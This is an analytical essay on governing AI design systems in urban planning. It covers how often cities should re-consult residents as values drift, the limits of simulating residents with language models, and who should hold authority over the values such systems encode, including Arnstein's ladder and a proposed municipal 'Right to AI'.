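A city could estimate v from its own surveys, but slow change is hard to detect. If 500 people answer a question in each of two surveys, the two results typically differ by about three percentage points by chance alone. With v = 0.02, three years of change in one direction would shift the result by six points, which the city would probably notice. With v = 0.002, the shift would be only 0.6 points, and the city couldn't distinguish it from no change.

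Underestimating v costs more than overestimating it. If v is really 0.02 and the city waits 13 years between consultations, its average cost rises from about 32,000 to 233,000 euros a year. If v is really 0.002 and the city consults every 2.8 years, the cost rises from about 7,000 to 21,000 euros a year. So it's better to start with a short interval and lengthen it if little changes.

The formula also treats the population as one group. Suppose four fifths of residents change at 0.002 a year and one fifth at 0.02. The average speed is 0.0056, which gives an interval of 6.6 years, and by then the faster group has moved by 13%. Since costs rise with the square of the distance, the city should average the squared speeds instead, which gives 4.8 years. If half the population moves in one direction and half moves in the opposite direction at the same speed, the average answer doesn't change.

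The city should keep each group's results separate and consult groups more often if their values change faster. It can't know in advance which groups those are, so the first few consultations have to include every group.

### Giving old answers less weight

After a second consultation, the developer can keep the old answers but give them less weight than the new ones. Discarding the old answers would be wasteful if most still hold, but weighting both sets equally would treat out-of-date answers as current.

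Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, which they first posted in 2024, adapted DPO, the training method from the Montréal project, in this way. The new version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the penalty for each comparison by a factor that shrinks with age:

loss = sum over all comparisons of γ^(age − 1) × (−log P)

P is the probability of the person's choice, according to the generator's implied scores. Age is the number of time steps since the person made that choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. If γ is 0.95, a choice from the latest step counts in full, one from ten steps earlier counts 60%, and one from fifty steps earlier counts 8%. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

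The main theoretical result, proved for a simplified class of models, is an upper bound on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. The bound grows with the square root of the total drift in preferences and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving it therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, while standard methods need only four times as many when preferences don't change.

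The proof assumes that the data include answers from every time step, so a city that consults people once a decade can't use years as its steps. It could count each consultation as a step, but then it would have only a few steps. The recommended γ also depends on the total amount of drift, which the city doesn't know.

Son and colleagues tested the method on a language model. In one experiment, they shifted the answers to survey questions about global issues from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians over 100 time steps. The discounted version predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. In other experiments the preferences switched suddenly, and the advantage was as much as 20% when the switch came late and reversed most of the answers. When preferences did not change, the discounted version did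 no worse than ordinary methods.

The researchers simulated drift in these experiments by replacing one country's answers with another's, or one automatic judge's with another's, so nobody changed their mind. The experiments show that the method can follow a change once it appears in the data, but not that people's values change in this pattern.

An answer's age is also a crude guide to whether it is out of date. A wheelchair user who asked for a step-free entrance ten time steps ago needs it just as much today, yet her answer would count only 60% as much as a new one. Developers should not discount binding requirements by age, but should ask people whether those requirements still apply.

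Discounting has a drawback even when values are stable. *Decentralized Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data via Temporal Weighting* (2026) proves that discounting leaves a tracking error that never shrinks to zero. With γ = 0.95, the newest batch of answers gets at least 5% of the total weight, however many batches came before. With equal weights, the hundredth batch would get 1%. A discounted model therefore keeps reacting to noise in the latest consultation.

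Later methods are designed to forget only what has changed. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services that picks chatbot answers for individual users. It tracks its certainty about different aspects of each user's taste. When a prediction is further off than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about the features involved in the mistake, but not about the rest. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones hasn't stopped caring about accuracy. Similarly, someone who now wants a door on the living room may still want as much daylight as before.

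The researchers tested selective forgetting on data from 1,500 people who had rated chatbot answers, and again simulated the changes in preference. It beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 percentage points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as a system that always picked its current best guess.

That system gets a reaction to every answer it picks, while a city gets far less feedback on its buildings. But the city could copy the idea by repeating a few old questions on each topic, such as privacy, daylight or noise. It can keep the old data on a topic unless people's answers have changed, in which case it can ask about that topic in full.

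### Fixed dates and triggers

A city can consult people again on fixed dates, or when something suggests that their judgements have changed. Fixed dates are better for catching slow changes that nobody complains about. Tenants who have got used to dark kitchens won't alert the city, and neither will children who have never seen a balcony. Consulting people at signs of change is better for shocks, which may come years before the next fixed date.

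Mushkani proposes using both in his thesis on Montréal. Cities would "re-commission" an AI system, meaning that they review it and decide again whether and how to use it, on a set schedule and also when one of these things happens:

- The people who live in or use a place change, or its uses do, in ways that alter what inclusion means there.
- The system drifts, or the coverage or quality of its data changes.
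- People remain undecided about contested criteria.
- Complaints cluster around a recurring harm or misunderstanding.
- A new policy changes the system's goals or the decisions it may inform.

A standing panel of residents would meet every quarter, with extra sessions for major projects and for triggers such as these. The meetings would fit around the city's annual budget, investment plans and maintenance seasons. Supplier contracts would set the schedule and price of updates in advance, which seems wise because a city has less bargaining power once it depends on a system.

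Quarterly meetings are far too frequent if each one is a full consultation. With the costs assumed earlier, consulting everyone every three months would be best only if v were about 0.76, meaning that about three quarters of people's preferences changed each year. A quarterly schedule makes more sense if the panel mostly reviews complaints and test results, and the city consults the wider population only when these give it a reason to.

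The triggers also need thresholds, which are hard to set. Suppose the city asks residents a few standard questions every quarter and starts a full consultation whenever the answers differ so much that chance alone would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time. Even if nobody's values change, the city has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm each year and an 87% chance over ten years. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. It is cheaper to repeat the questions after an alarm and consult everyone only if the difference is still there.

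Complaints are biased because people with time and confidence complain more. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, suggest other sources, including large international values surveys and ValueMonitor, a program that traces values in written texts even when the texts don't name them. A city could run such a program on local news and planning objections. This would help include people who write but don't complain, though it would still miss people who neither write nor complain.

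Each time the city consults people again, it should repeat the old questions but also include some new pictures and some open questions about what has begun to matter to them. Repeated questions are the best way to measure how fast answers change, but they can miss a new value or a change in what an existing value means. Van Der Weij and colleagues give the example of wind turbines, which engineers designed mainly for sustainability. Later studies found that the noise could harm the health of people living nearby. Asking people again which turbine looks most sustainable would not have revealed this.

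### Review cycles that already exist

Planning law already requires governments to review their plans. In England, councils have had to review their local plans at least every five years since 2018, and the plan-making system now being introduced keeps the five-year interval. A review may conclude that nothing needs to change. Most Californian cities must update the housing part of their general plan every eight years. In Japan, the City Planning Act requires prefectures to survey population, employment, land use and traffic about every five years.

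Building codes are also updated on a schedule. California publishes a new edition of its code every three years, and the latest took effect on 1 January 2026. But legislatures can interrupt these schedules. In 2025 the state suspended most changes to residential building standards until June 2031 to hold down the cost of housing.

England's building regulations have no such fixed cycle, and ministers amend them when they see a reason. In June 2017, a fire spread through combustible cladding on Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise homes from December 2018. The fire triggered this change, which shows the danger of relying on a trigger that occurs only after people have been harmed.

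The intervals in the illustration were invented, so their similarity to these cycles of three to eight years is not evidence for either. Governments chose the cycles largely for administrative reasons. The reviews also tend to focus on facts such as how many homes an area needs, which a council can update without learning whether people still want an open courtyard.

Still, the cycles are useful because a council that is already consulting people about its plan can add questions for its design system at little extra cost. If this cut the price of a consultation from 60,000 euros to 7,500, the best interval between consultations would halve. The slowly changing city would then consult people every six and a half years, close to the English schedule, instead of every 13.

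### Can a language model answer in the meantime?

Simulated residents are language models told to answer as a resident with a given profile would. They are cheap and always available, which makes them tempting to use between consultations. Several planning studies already use them in place of real people.

Intelli-Planner, the land-use system, used GPT-3.5 to simulate residents, developers and officials. They rated the different kinds of area in each plan as excellent, good, average or poor, and gave reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average satisfaction rose from 0.51 with the existing district to 0.74 with the new plan in Beijing, from 0.67 to 0.75 in Chicago, and from 0.66 to 0.73 in Madrid.

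Satisfaction was the only one of the system's five scores that was higher for the existing district than for a random plan in all three cities. This is a small sign that these ratings are reasonable, although the margin in Beijing was just 0.012. But no real resident rated a plan in these experiments. Yong and colleagues checked that the ratings stayed stable when repeated, but a language model can be consistently wrong about what people in Madrid want.

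Ni, Wang and colleagues (2024) went further in *LiPUP-MA* and had simulated residents live in the plan. They created 300 residents for a district of Beijing and 300 for one in Berlin, with profiles drawn from population statistics. Each resident spent a simulated day going to work, shops and parks, and commented after every trip on the places and the journey. A planning program used the comments to change the land use, and this cycle ran three times. The paper's current version uses language models from 2026.

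| | Beijing, before | Beijing, after | Berlin, before | Berlin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip | 448 m | 364 m | 652 m | 564 m |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.69 | 2.57 | 3.12 |

Each of these results comes from a single simulated day, so we don't know how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the simulation. The gain in satisfaction in Beijing is small enough that it could be due to this variation.

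Three researchers from Ni and colleagues' project read the records of 50 simulated residents and scored the residents' satisfaction. The language model's scores agreed with theirs 86% of the time. This shows that the model scores an invented diary much as a researcher does, but it doesn't show whether anyone in that part of Beijing has days like the ones in the diaries. Ni and colleagues suggest calibrating the simulation against real surveys.

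In one test, they repeated the second cycle using comments on the original plan instead of comments on the revised one, and the resulting plan was worse. Feedback evidently goes out of date when the plan changes, even if the people stay the same. With real residents, that would be a reason to consult them again after each major revision as well as every few years.

Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, simulated a referendum on public transport in Chicago and Houston. The 27 proposals combined low, medium or high levels of fares, a sales tax and a fee for drivers. Language models voted on behalf of the cities' communities, and the researchers compared the results with a standard transport model's recommendations.

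The simulated voters and the transport model mostly agreed, but the voters disliked taxes more than the model's recommendations implied they should. Perhaps the simulated voters were wrong, or perhaps real voters dislike taxes too and the transport model is wrong. Comparing two models can't settle this, and results from a real transport referendum would have been a much better test.

The referendum also gave each community a single simulated representative, which hides any disagreement within it. The explanations from Claude 3.5 varied more in tone than those from GPT-4o, which were uniformly positive and therefore a poor substitute for a public meeting on an issue like parking.

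Research outside planning suggests this flattening is a general problem. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When the models played members of a group, their answers tended to resemble what outsiders imagine the group thinks, and varied less than real members' answers. A simulated "devout Muslim woman in eastern Saudi Arabia" would probably want closed doors every time, whereas real women there disagreed about them.

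A city that tracks values by surveying simulated residents could also mistake a software update for a change in what real residents value. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT answer an American opinion survey as various respondents. The averages were close to the real ones, but the individual answers varied too little, and the same instructions gave different results three months later.

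A simulation is just as likely to make the opposite error and miss a real change in residents' views. A language model learns from text written before a certain date, so by default its simulated residents hold the views people had expressed by then. The purpose of consulting people again is to detect changes since that date, and giving the model recent news helps only with changes that somebody has written about.

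Newer models may imitate people much better than the ones in these two studies. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed real people for two hours each and had a language model answer as each of them. The simulated answers to a large social survey matched the participants' real answers about 85% as well as the participants matched those answers themselves when they retook the survey two weeks later. This is impressive, but the method starts with a very thorough consultation, and the interviews go out of date like any other answers.

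A city can still use simulated residents to prepare for a consultation, for example to find confusing questions or to spot that a plan puts the only school across a main road. It could also test them by giving them residents' answers from one consultation and having them predict the answers to the next. If they predicted the changes correctly for each group, the city could reasonably consult people somewhat less often. Until they pass such a test, it shouldn't count their answers as new evidence about what its residents value.

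### What retraining leaves standing

Consulting people again, even on a perfect schedule, can correct only future designs. If homes last a hundred years, a city replaces about 1% of them each year, so ten years after it corrects its AI system, about nine in ten homes will still predate the correction.

This problem is older than AI design systems. Engineers designed many of today's energy and transport systems before sustainability was a central value, and societies now struggle to fit it in, according to the entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, for a project led by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel at Delft.

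In *Design for value change* (2018), van de Poel proposes expecting values to change and designing for that from the start. He later developed the idea with Van Der Weij and colleagues. They recommend designing for adaptability, flexibility in use and value robustness.

An adaptable design is one that people can physically change. 4TU.Ethics' *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) gives the example of modular buildings that later owners can reconfigure to suit values nobody foresaw. Habraken's changeable interiors are an earlier version of this idea.

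Flexibility in use means people can use a thing differently without altering it. The researchers give the example of a thermostat that residents can set by hand, so someone who comes to care more about saving energy can turn it down. In a home, four rooms of similar size are more flexible than one large living room and three tiny bedrooms, because any of them can become an office, a guest room or a place to pray.

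A value-robust design remains good enough if people come to rank or interpret their values differently. To find one, Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values that people might hold and choosing the design that scores best on average across them. Suppose an architect rates three plans from 0 to 10:

| | Today's values | Privacy matters more | Saving energy matters more | Average |
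|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Plan Q | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Plan R | 10 | 10 | 2 | 7.3 |

Between P and Q, the rule selects Q, which scores two points lower today but is safer later. That seems right for a building that will stand for a century. But R has the highest average, even though it would serve people who want to save energy very badly. Choosing by average can therefore select a plan that isn't "good enough" under some sets of values. For permanent features, it would be safer to first reject any plan that falls below a minimum under any plausible set of values, then compare the averages of the rest.

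Someone also has to decide which future values are plausible. If an architect lists only variations on her own taste, her favourite plan will seem robust. Asking residents open questions in each consultation would help, because values that a few of them already mention are better candidates than values the architect makes up.

The recommended properties can conflict with technical robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change. Van Der Weij and colleagues distinguish this from value robustness and warn that designers may sacrifice adaptability to achieve technical robustness. For example, thick concrete walls between rooms may keep a home cool through hotter summers, but they also fix its layout for as long as it stands.

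The city can consult people less often where designers manage to make mistakes easier to correct. In the formula, cutting the cost of error to an eighth doubles the best interval between consultations. The city can then focus consultations on what will be hardest to change, such as the position of stairs, the distance between buildings and the line of a street.

Changing an adaptable building also requires permission. The women in Jeddah disliked their tinted windows, which a glazier could have replaced in an afternoon, but the landlord owned the windows.

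## Who has the authority to set and revise the values

People who compare pictures for a design system usually have no more power over the result than the women in Jeddah had over their landlords' windows, because someone else decides what to do with their opinions.

### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the classic account of the difference between being asked and having power. Arnstein ranked eight things that officials called participation by how much power residents got. She had advised the US government on residents' involvement in Model Cities, a programme to renew poor neighbourhoods.

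| Rung | What residents get |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support |
| 2. Therapy | Sessions meant to correct their own behaviour |
| 3. Informing | Facts, with no way to respond |
| 4. Consultation | A survey or hearing, with no assurance that anyone will act on it |
| 5. Placation | The right to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone |
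| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the seats, or a veto |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme or institution |

Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. She calls the first two non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She admits that the ladder is a simplification, because residents disagree among themselves, as do officials, and real programmes might need 150 rungs.

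Consultation can leave people without power, and it can also produce misleading answers. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them didn't know what else they could have asked for. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. A design system offers people an even narrower choice, between two public squares, with no way to say they would rather have a clinic.

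Consultation sometimes works, but in Denver it depended on planners who were willing to listen. They had assumed that residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed lessons in how to spend money. When the residents explained that these stores also gave credit and cashed their pay cheques, the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead.

Residents of Philadelphia gained some authority over city plans by refusing to endorse an application of more than 400 pages that the city had written without them. They rewrote the section on participation, and the city accepted it word for word. Their organisation received five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, money for its own staff, and a right to settle any differences before a plan went to the city council, which kept the final veto.

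Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because residents forced them to. Cities are therefore unlikely to give residents power over a design system just because a researcher recommends it.

### Five decisions in a finished product

Suppose a city buys a program built on the Place Pulse votes that scores streets for safety. Other people will have made most of the decisions about values before the city signs the contract.

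| Decision | Who made it | What the city can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Which data to learn from | The researchers who chose the cities and photographs | Pay for retraining on local photographs, if the supplier allows it |
| Which criteria to use | The researchers who wrote the six questions | Ignore some of the scores |
| Whose judgement to use | Internet users who chose to take part | Run its own survey |
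| How to combine the answers | The developers who turned votes into one score | Ask for separate results by group, if the data allow it |
| When to review the system | The supplier, through its updates | Put a date in the contract before signing |

None of these people set out to govern the city, and the council that approves the purchase may discuss little except the price. Earlier decisions also limit later ones. If nobody included a question about step-free access, recruiting more wheelchair users to compare the pictures won't add one. A panel of residents that first meets after the purchase can therefore change little.

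A project can also be on different rungs for different decisions. In Montréal, participants helped define the criteria for public spaces, which is close to partnership. Mushkani records that the research team controlled later stages, including the model's design and the final analysis. The participants therefore influenced what "inclusive" meant, but not the decision to reduce their answers to a single label by majority vote.

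### A municipal Right to AI

In the 2026 thesis that brings the Montréal projects together, Mushkani proposes that cities recognise a "Right to AI". It extends the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", which is residents' right to shape their city together. The Right to AI would give communities the power to change a system's goals, restrict its uses or withdraw it, whereas many proposed AI rights protect individuals, for instance by letting them demand an explanation.

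Mushkani illustrates the procedure with a Montréal department that wants to use AI to find inaccessible pavements and prioritise repairs. Before buying anything, the department would write a charter stating the system's purpose and prohibited uses. For example, nobody could later use the scores as evidence for fining property owners without separate authorisation.

The city would then keep two public records:

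- A value register lists the standards for judging pavements, with a working definition of each and the limits of measuring it. It separates agreed standards, which can serve as benchmarks, from contested ones, which people must discuss before the system's scores can justify action.
- A disagreement log records where people differ, their reasons, and what depends on the answer. An entry might note that some residents feel safer with police on a street and others feel less safe, so the city may not redesign the street on the basis of one safety score.

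A standing panel of 12 to 18 residents would review the log and update the register. The city would fill most seats by sampling, so that members reflect the population's diversity, and would give a few seats to interested organisations. Staff could advise but not vote. Members would receive pay, childcare and translation. If the system caused harm or the city used it for something new, the panel could recommend a pause, a revision or withdrawal.

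A city can't pause a system that the supplier controls, so the contract has to give the city that power. Mushkani would ban the purchase of any system that the city can't inspect. The supplier would have to give independent reviewers access to the data, the records of use and the responsible staff. The contract would also let the city return to an earlier version of the system, and would set out how to end the arrangement and what happens to the data afterwards.

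Residents could appeal at four levels. They could ask for a correction to public information, contest a particular score, contest a use that goes beyond the charter, or demand a review of the whole system. An office independent of the project would hear appeals and could commission an audit.

The weak point is the panel's limited power. Mushkani says the panel should be able to block a badly framed system at the start of a project. Once the system is running, though, the panel can only recommend a pause, and a council committee authorises the most important uses. A panel that can only recommend is on the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, placation, although the thesis relies on that ladder to argue that participation must mean power. A small change would move the panel up a rung. A recommended pause could take effect at once and last until the council overrules it in a public vote, with reasons.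 The council would keep the final say, but it could no longer keep the system running by ignoring the panel's recommendation.

The Right to AI is a proposal that, Mushkani says, has not been through a full municipal cycle of purchase, use, complaints, updates and withdrawal. The Montréal studies support some of its assumptions, including that residents can define criteria and will still disagree after discussion. They provide no evidence that a panel could stop a city from doing what it wants. Mushkani warns that a city could complete every document and carry on as before, so he would judge the procedure by whether it changes decisions. A city could test this by giving panels to half of a set of similar projects and comparing how many AI uses each half restricts or abandons.

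### When complaints should force a correction

A panel that meets every quarter will miss many everyday faults. If an image generator keeps leaving ramps out of a city's plans, correcting one picture for one resident won't help much either. Mushkani (2025), in *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations*, proposes that residents file structured complaints about such patterns, and that the city must act when a complaint's score passes a threshold:

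score = s × (1 − exp(−n/τ)) × r × q

Here s is the severity of the harm, r is how representative the complainants are, and q is the quality of the evidence, each from 0 to 1. The number of complainants is n, and τ sets how quickly extra complainants stop making a difference.

Suppose τ is 10, and 20 people file a complaint with s = 0.6, r = 0.5 and q = 0.7. The score is 0.18, which passes a threshold of 0.12. If an organised group adds another 180 people, the score rises only to 0.21. If the enlarged group is also half as representative, the score falls to about 0.11, which is below the threshold, so the city no longer has to act. The formula therefore protects fairly well against campaigns that rely on numbers alone.

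Mushkani suggests measuring representativeness by how well the complainants match the whole population, which could also silence a small minority. Twenty wheelchair users who complain about missing ramps match the population badly, even though they are the people best placed to notice. The city should instead compare complainants with the people the fault affects. Someone would then have to decide whom it affects, which is another decision about values.

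The only test used 240 simulated complaints, and the reported percentages imply that 156 deserved a correction. With a threshold of 0.12, the city would act on 117 of those 156 and miss 39. It would also act on 9 complaints that did not deserve a correction. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions about complaints, so they show how a threshold affects the balance between missed harms and unnecessary work, but not how well it would work in a real city.

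Developers could respond by rewording the instructions to the generator, adding better examples to its training data, or adjusting the preferences it learned. Mushkani assumes that rewording is faster but that the fault returns more often. A rotating jury of residents would check each correction before the city closed the case. This gives residents some power over the result, provided the city can't close a case without them.

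### Styles chosen by governments

Governments can also decide without asking residents about particular designs. In August 2025, President Trump's order *Making Federal Architecture Beautiful Again* (Federal Register, 2025) made classical architecture the default for federal buildings in Washington, DC. Elsewhere, it made traditional and classical designs the preferred choice for courthouses, agency headquarters and most other federal buildings that cost more than $50 million. Officials who want to approve something else, such as a Brutalist design, must notify the president and explain why.

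The order requires such designs to command respect from the "general public", which it defines to exclude artists, architects, engineers, critics, professors of architecture and people in the building industry. But it doesn't require officials to ask this public about any design, and it gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Administration to Make Federal Architecture Beautiful Again* (2025) justifies a default style on the grounds that most taxpayers want classical, regionally inspired buildings. Even if they do, a default means that people who prefer something else lose nearly every time.

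Saudi Arabia has gone further, because its rules also cover private buildings. In March 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched a map of 19 regional styles drawn from urban and historical studies of local building traditions (Saudi Gazette, *Crown Prince launches Saudi Architecture Characters Map to celebrate Kingdom’s architectural heritage*, 2025). He also chairs the committee that oversees the guidelines (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia launches second phase of design guidelines for national architecture*, 2025). A later phase includes guidelines for housing (Amlak, *The fourth phase of the implementation of the Saudi Architecture Design Guidelines*).

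When someone applies for a building licence in Taif, the government's online platform lists the local guidelines as requirements, a vice minister said in Arab News' *Saudi Architecture Characters Map begins implementation with digital tools and training* (2025). He described workshops with architects, large developers and the state's biggest building projects, but none in which residents chose or rejected a style. In Riyadh, the authorities resumed issuing development permits along the central commercial axis as they introduced design guidelines there, according to Arab News' *Riyadh rolls out urban design guidelines* (2026).

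Whoever controls permits also controls what future design systems learn. If every new building in Taif follows the guidelines, a generator trained on those buildings will reproduce the committee's choices as if they were local custom.

### For and against deciding from above

An elected government has a good claim to decide about public buildings. Everyone pays for a federal courthouse, not just the people who live near it. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and elections reach many people who would never attend a planning meeting.

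National rules can also protect people from local majorities. If most residents of a town prefer an entrance with steps, a national accessibility law can still require a ramp. A government can also preserve regional differences that the market would erase. A developer who builds the same glass block everywhere imposes a style too, without any public decision. The Saudi rules leave some freedom, since each style has traditional, transitional and contemporary versions, as Al Amir reports in *Saudi Arabia unveils Architecture Characters Map to generate 34,000 jobs*.

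The argument from elections doesn't support the Saudi map, because Saudis don't elect their national government. It is also weaker than it looks in the United States, because few Americans choose a president for his views on architecture, so an election win is little evidence of what voters want from a courthouse. The rule can also change much faster than the buildings. Trump signed a similar order in 2020, Biden rescinded it in 2021, and Trump brought the policy back in 2025. A courthouse takes years to design and build, then stands through many presidencies.

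In 1962 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a US senator, wrote the government's principles for federal architecture. He was wary of official styles, and the principles said that design should flow from architects to the government. The 2025 order reverses this, so that design flows from the government's needs and the public's preferences to architects. The American Institute of Architects opposes the order because it limits design choices and reduces community involvement, according to the trade publication Buildings. Architects have an obvious interest in protecting their design choices, but the complaint about community involvement doesn't depend on that interest.

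Moynihan trusted elected councils to represent their communities. Arnstein quotes Adam Walinsky's reply about Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor area of New York with 450,000 people. Its residents could vote, but the rest of the city outvoted them. The area had one high school, had received no urban renewal money for years, and got its first congressman only in 1968, after a lawsuit.

These arguments support national authority over minimum standards much more than over appearance. The need for ramps is the same in every town, and a local majority may ignore it. Taste in façades varies more, and a government that picks one style for everybody can't claim to be preventing serious harm.

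### Cost, capture and selection

Giving residents power costs more than asking for their opinion, because they need their own experts. Philadelphia paid the residents' organisation more than $20,000 a month, or roughly $2 million a year in today's money. A panel of 15 would cost far less, but it will have trouble disagreeing with the city's staff and the supplier if they are its only sources of information. Mushkani would limit the cost by matching the procedure to the stakes. A tool for internal analysis would need only documentation and an occasional review, while a system that influences spending would need the full procedure.

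Organised groups can capture any of these arrangements. In Model Cities, some residents attended three to five meetings a week, and participants were more often upwardly mobile workers than unemployed or young people. Choosing members by lot helps because lobbies can't volunteer for a random draw, but they can still seek the seats reserved for organisations. Mushkani adds limited terms, conflict-of-interest rules and independent facilitators. Governments can be captured too, and it may be easier to persuade a few presidential advisers to adopt an official style than to persuade residents in a thousand towns.

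Whoever selects the panel can also influence its conclusions. A mayor who picks all 15 members can choose people who are likely to agree, and would then rarely need to overrule them. A lottery removes most of that power, but someone still has to decide who is in the pool. Using the electoral roll would leave out children and most foreign residents, who also use the streets. It would be better for the office that hears appeals to run the lottery than the department buying the system, and that office should publish the rules before the draw.

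Even a fair random draw often leaves small groups off a panel. If 5% of residents use a wheelchair, the chance that a random panel of 15 includes none of them is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Reserving a seat solves this for one group, but a city has more small groups than a panel has seats, and one member can lose every vote by 14 to 1. Minorities therefore need protection that doesn't depend on winning votes, such as binding accessibility standards and the right to appeal.

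### Minorities inside a self-governing community

If outsiders keep misunderstanding a neighbourhood, one remedy is to let its residents control their own design system. Arnstein lists several objections to community control, including that it costs more, splits up public services and gives opportunists a chance to take over. She takes these seriously, but points out that other ways of ending residents' powerlessness had failed.

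Her list leaves out the danger that the community's majority may mistreat its own members. Suppose a devout neighbourhood wins control of the system that designs its housing, and its council requires screened windows in every flat. The city can no longer impose living rooms that people can see into from outside, but a woman who wants more daylight now has to argue with her neighbours as well as her landlord.

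In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka supports external protections, which shield a minority from decisions by the wider society, and opposes internal restrictions, which a group uses to limit its own members' basic liberties. On this view, the neighbourhood may reject a citywide model that puts every living room on the street, but it may not force a household to screen its windows when nobody else's privacy is at stake.

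Chandran Kukathas, another political philosopher, gives groups more freedom, provided members can leave. The freedom to leave is a weak safeguard in housing, because someone who leaves the neighbourhood may lose an affordable flat and daily contact with her family. Staying therefore doesn't show that she agrees, and she needs a right of appeal to a body outside the community. Some members will object that this brings back the outsiders they wanted to escape, and they will be partly right, so the body should be able to protect individual residents but not redesign the neighbourhood.

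### Who decides who decides?

Someone has to set up each of these bodies. The city council creates the office that draws the panel, and an election law determines who votes for the council. This seems to lead to an endless regress:

1. A decision has authority only if the people who made it were entitled to make it.
2. People become entitled to decide only through an earlier decision that had authority.
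3. So every decision needs an earlier one, without end, and nobody ever has authority.

The second premise is doubtful. A woman has a say over who can see into her bedroom because of what is at stake for her, not because a committee granted it. Neighbours have a claim to be heard about a tower that will shade their school for a similar reason. People will still disagree about how much say a given stake deserves, and somebody has to settle the hard cases. But they can give reasons for their answers, so the chain of earlier decisions can end.

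A more practical reply is to start from existing institutions. The elected council chooses the panel's members because most people accept its authority. Waiting for a perfect way to set up the panel would leave the supplier in charge. This lets the work begin, but it doesn't answer people whom those institutions have failed, such as the residents of Bedford-Stuyvesant.

The question of who should set and revise the values can get a better answer if no body has the last word on everything. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea, and political authority may work in a similar way. The panel can challenge the council's design system, an independent office can order a new draw if the panel was badly chosen, and voters can replace the council. Each of these bodies may have a flawed origin, but the others can correct some of its mistakes.

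This works better for software than for buildings, because a city can retrain a model next year, but a tower that a badly chosen panel approved will still be standing. The first panel also has an advantage over later ones because it writes the register they inherit. To limit this, the founding rules could make the register expire after two years unless a newly drawn panel renews it. A bad start would then affect only the buildings approved in those two years, and nobody would have to campaign to undo it.
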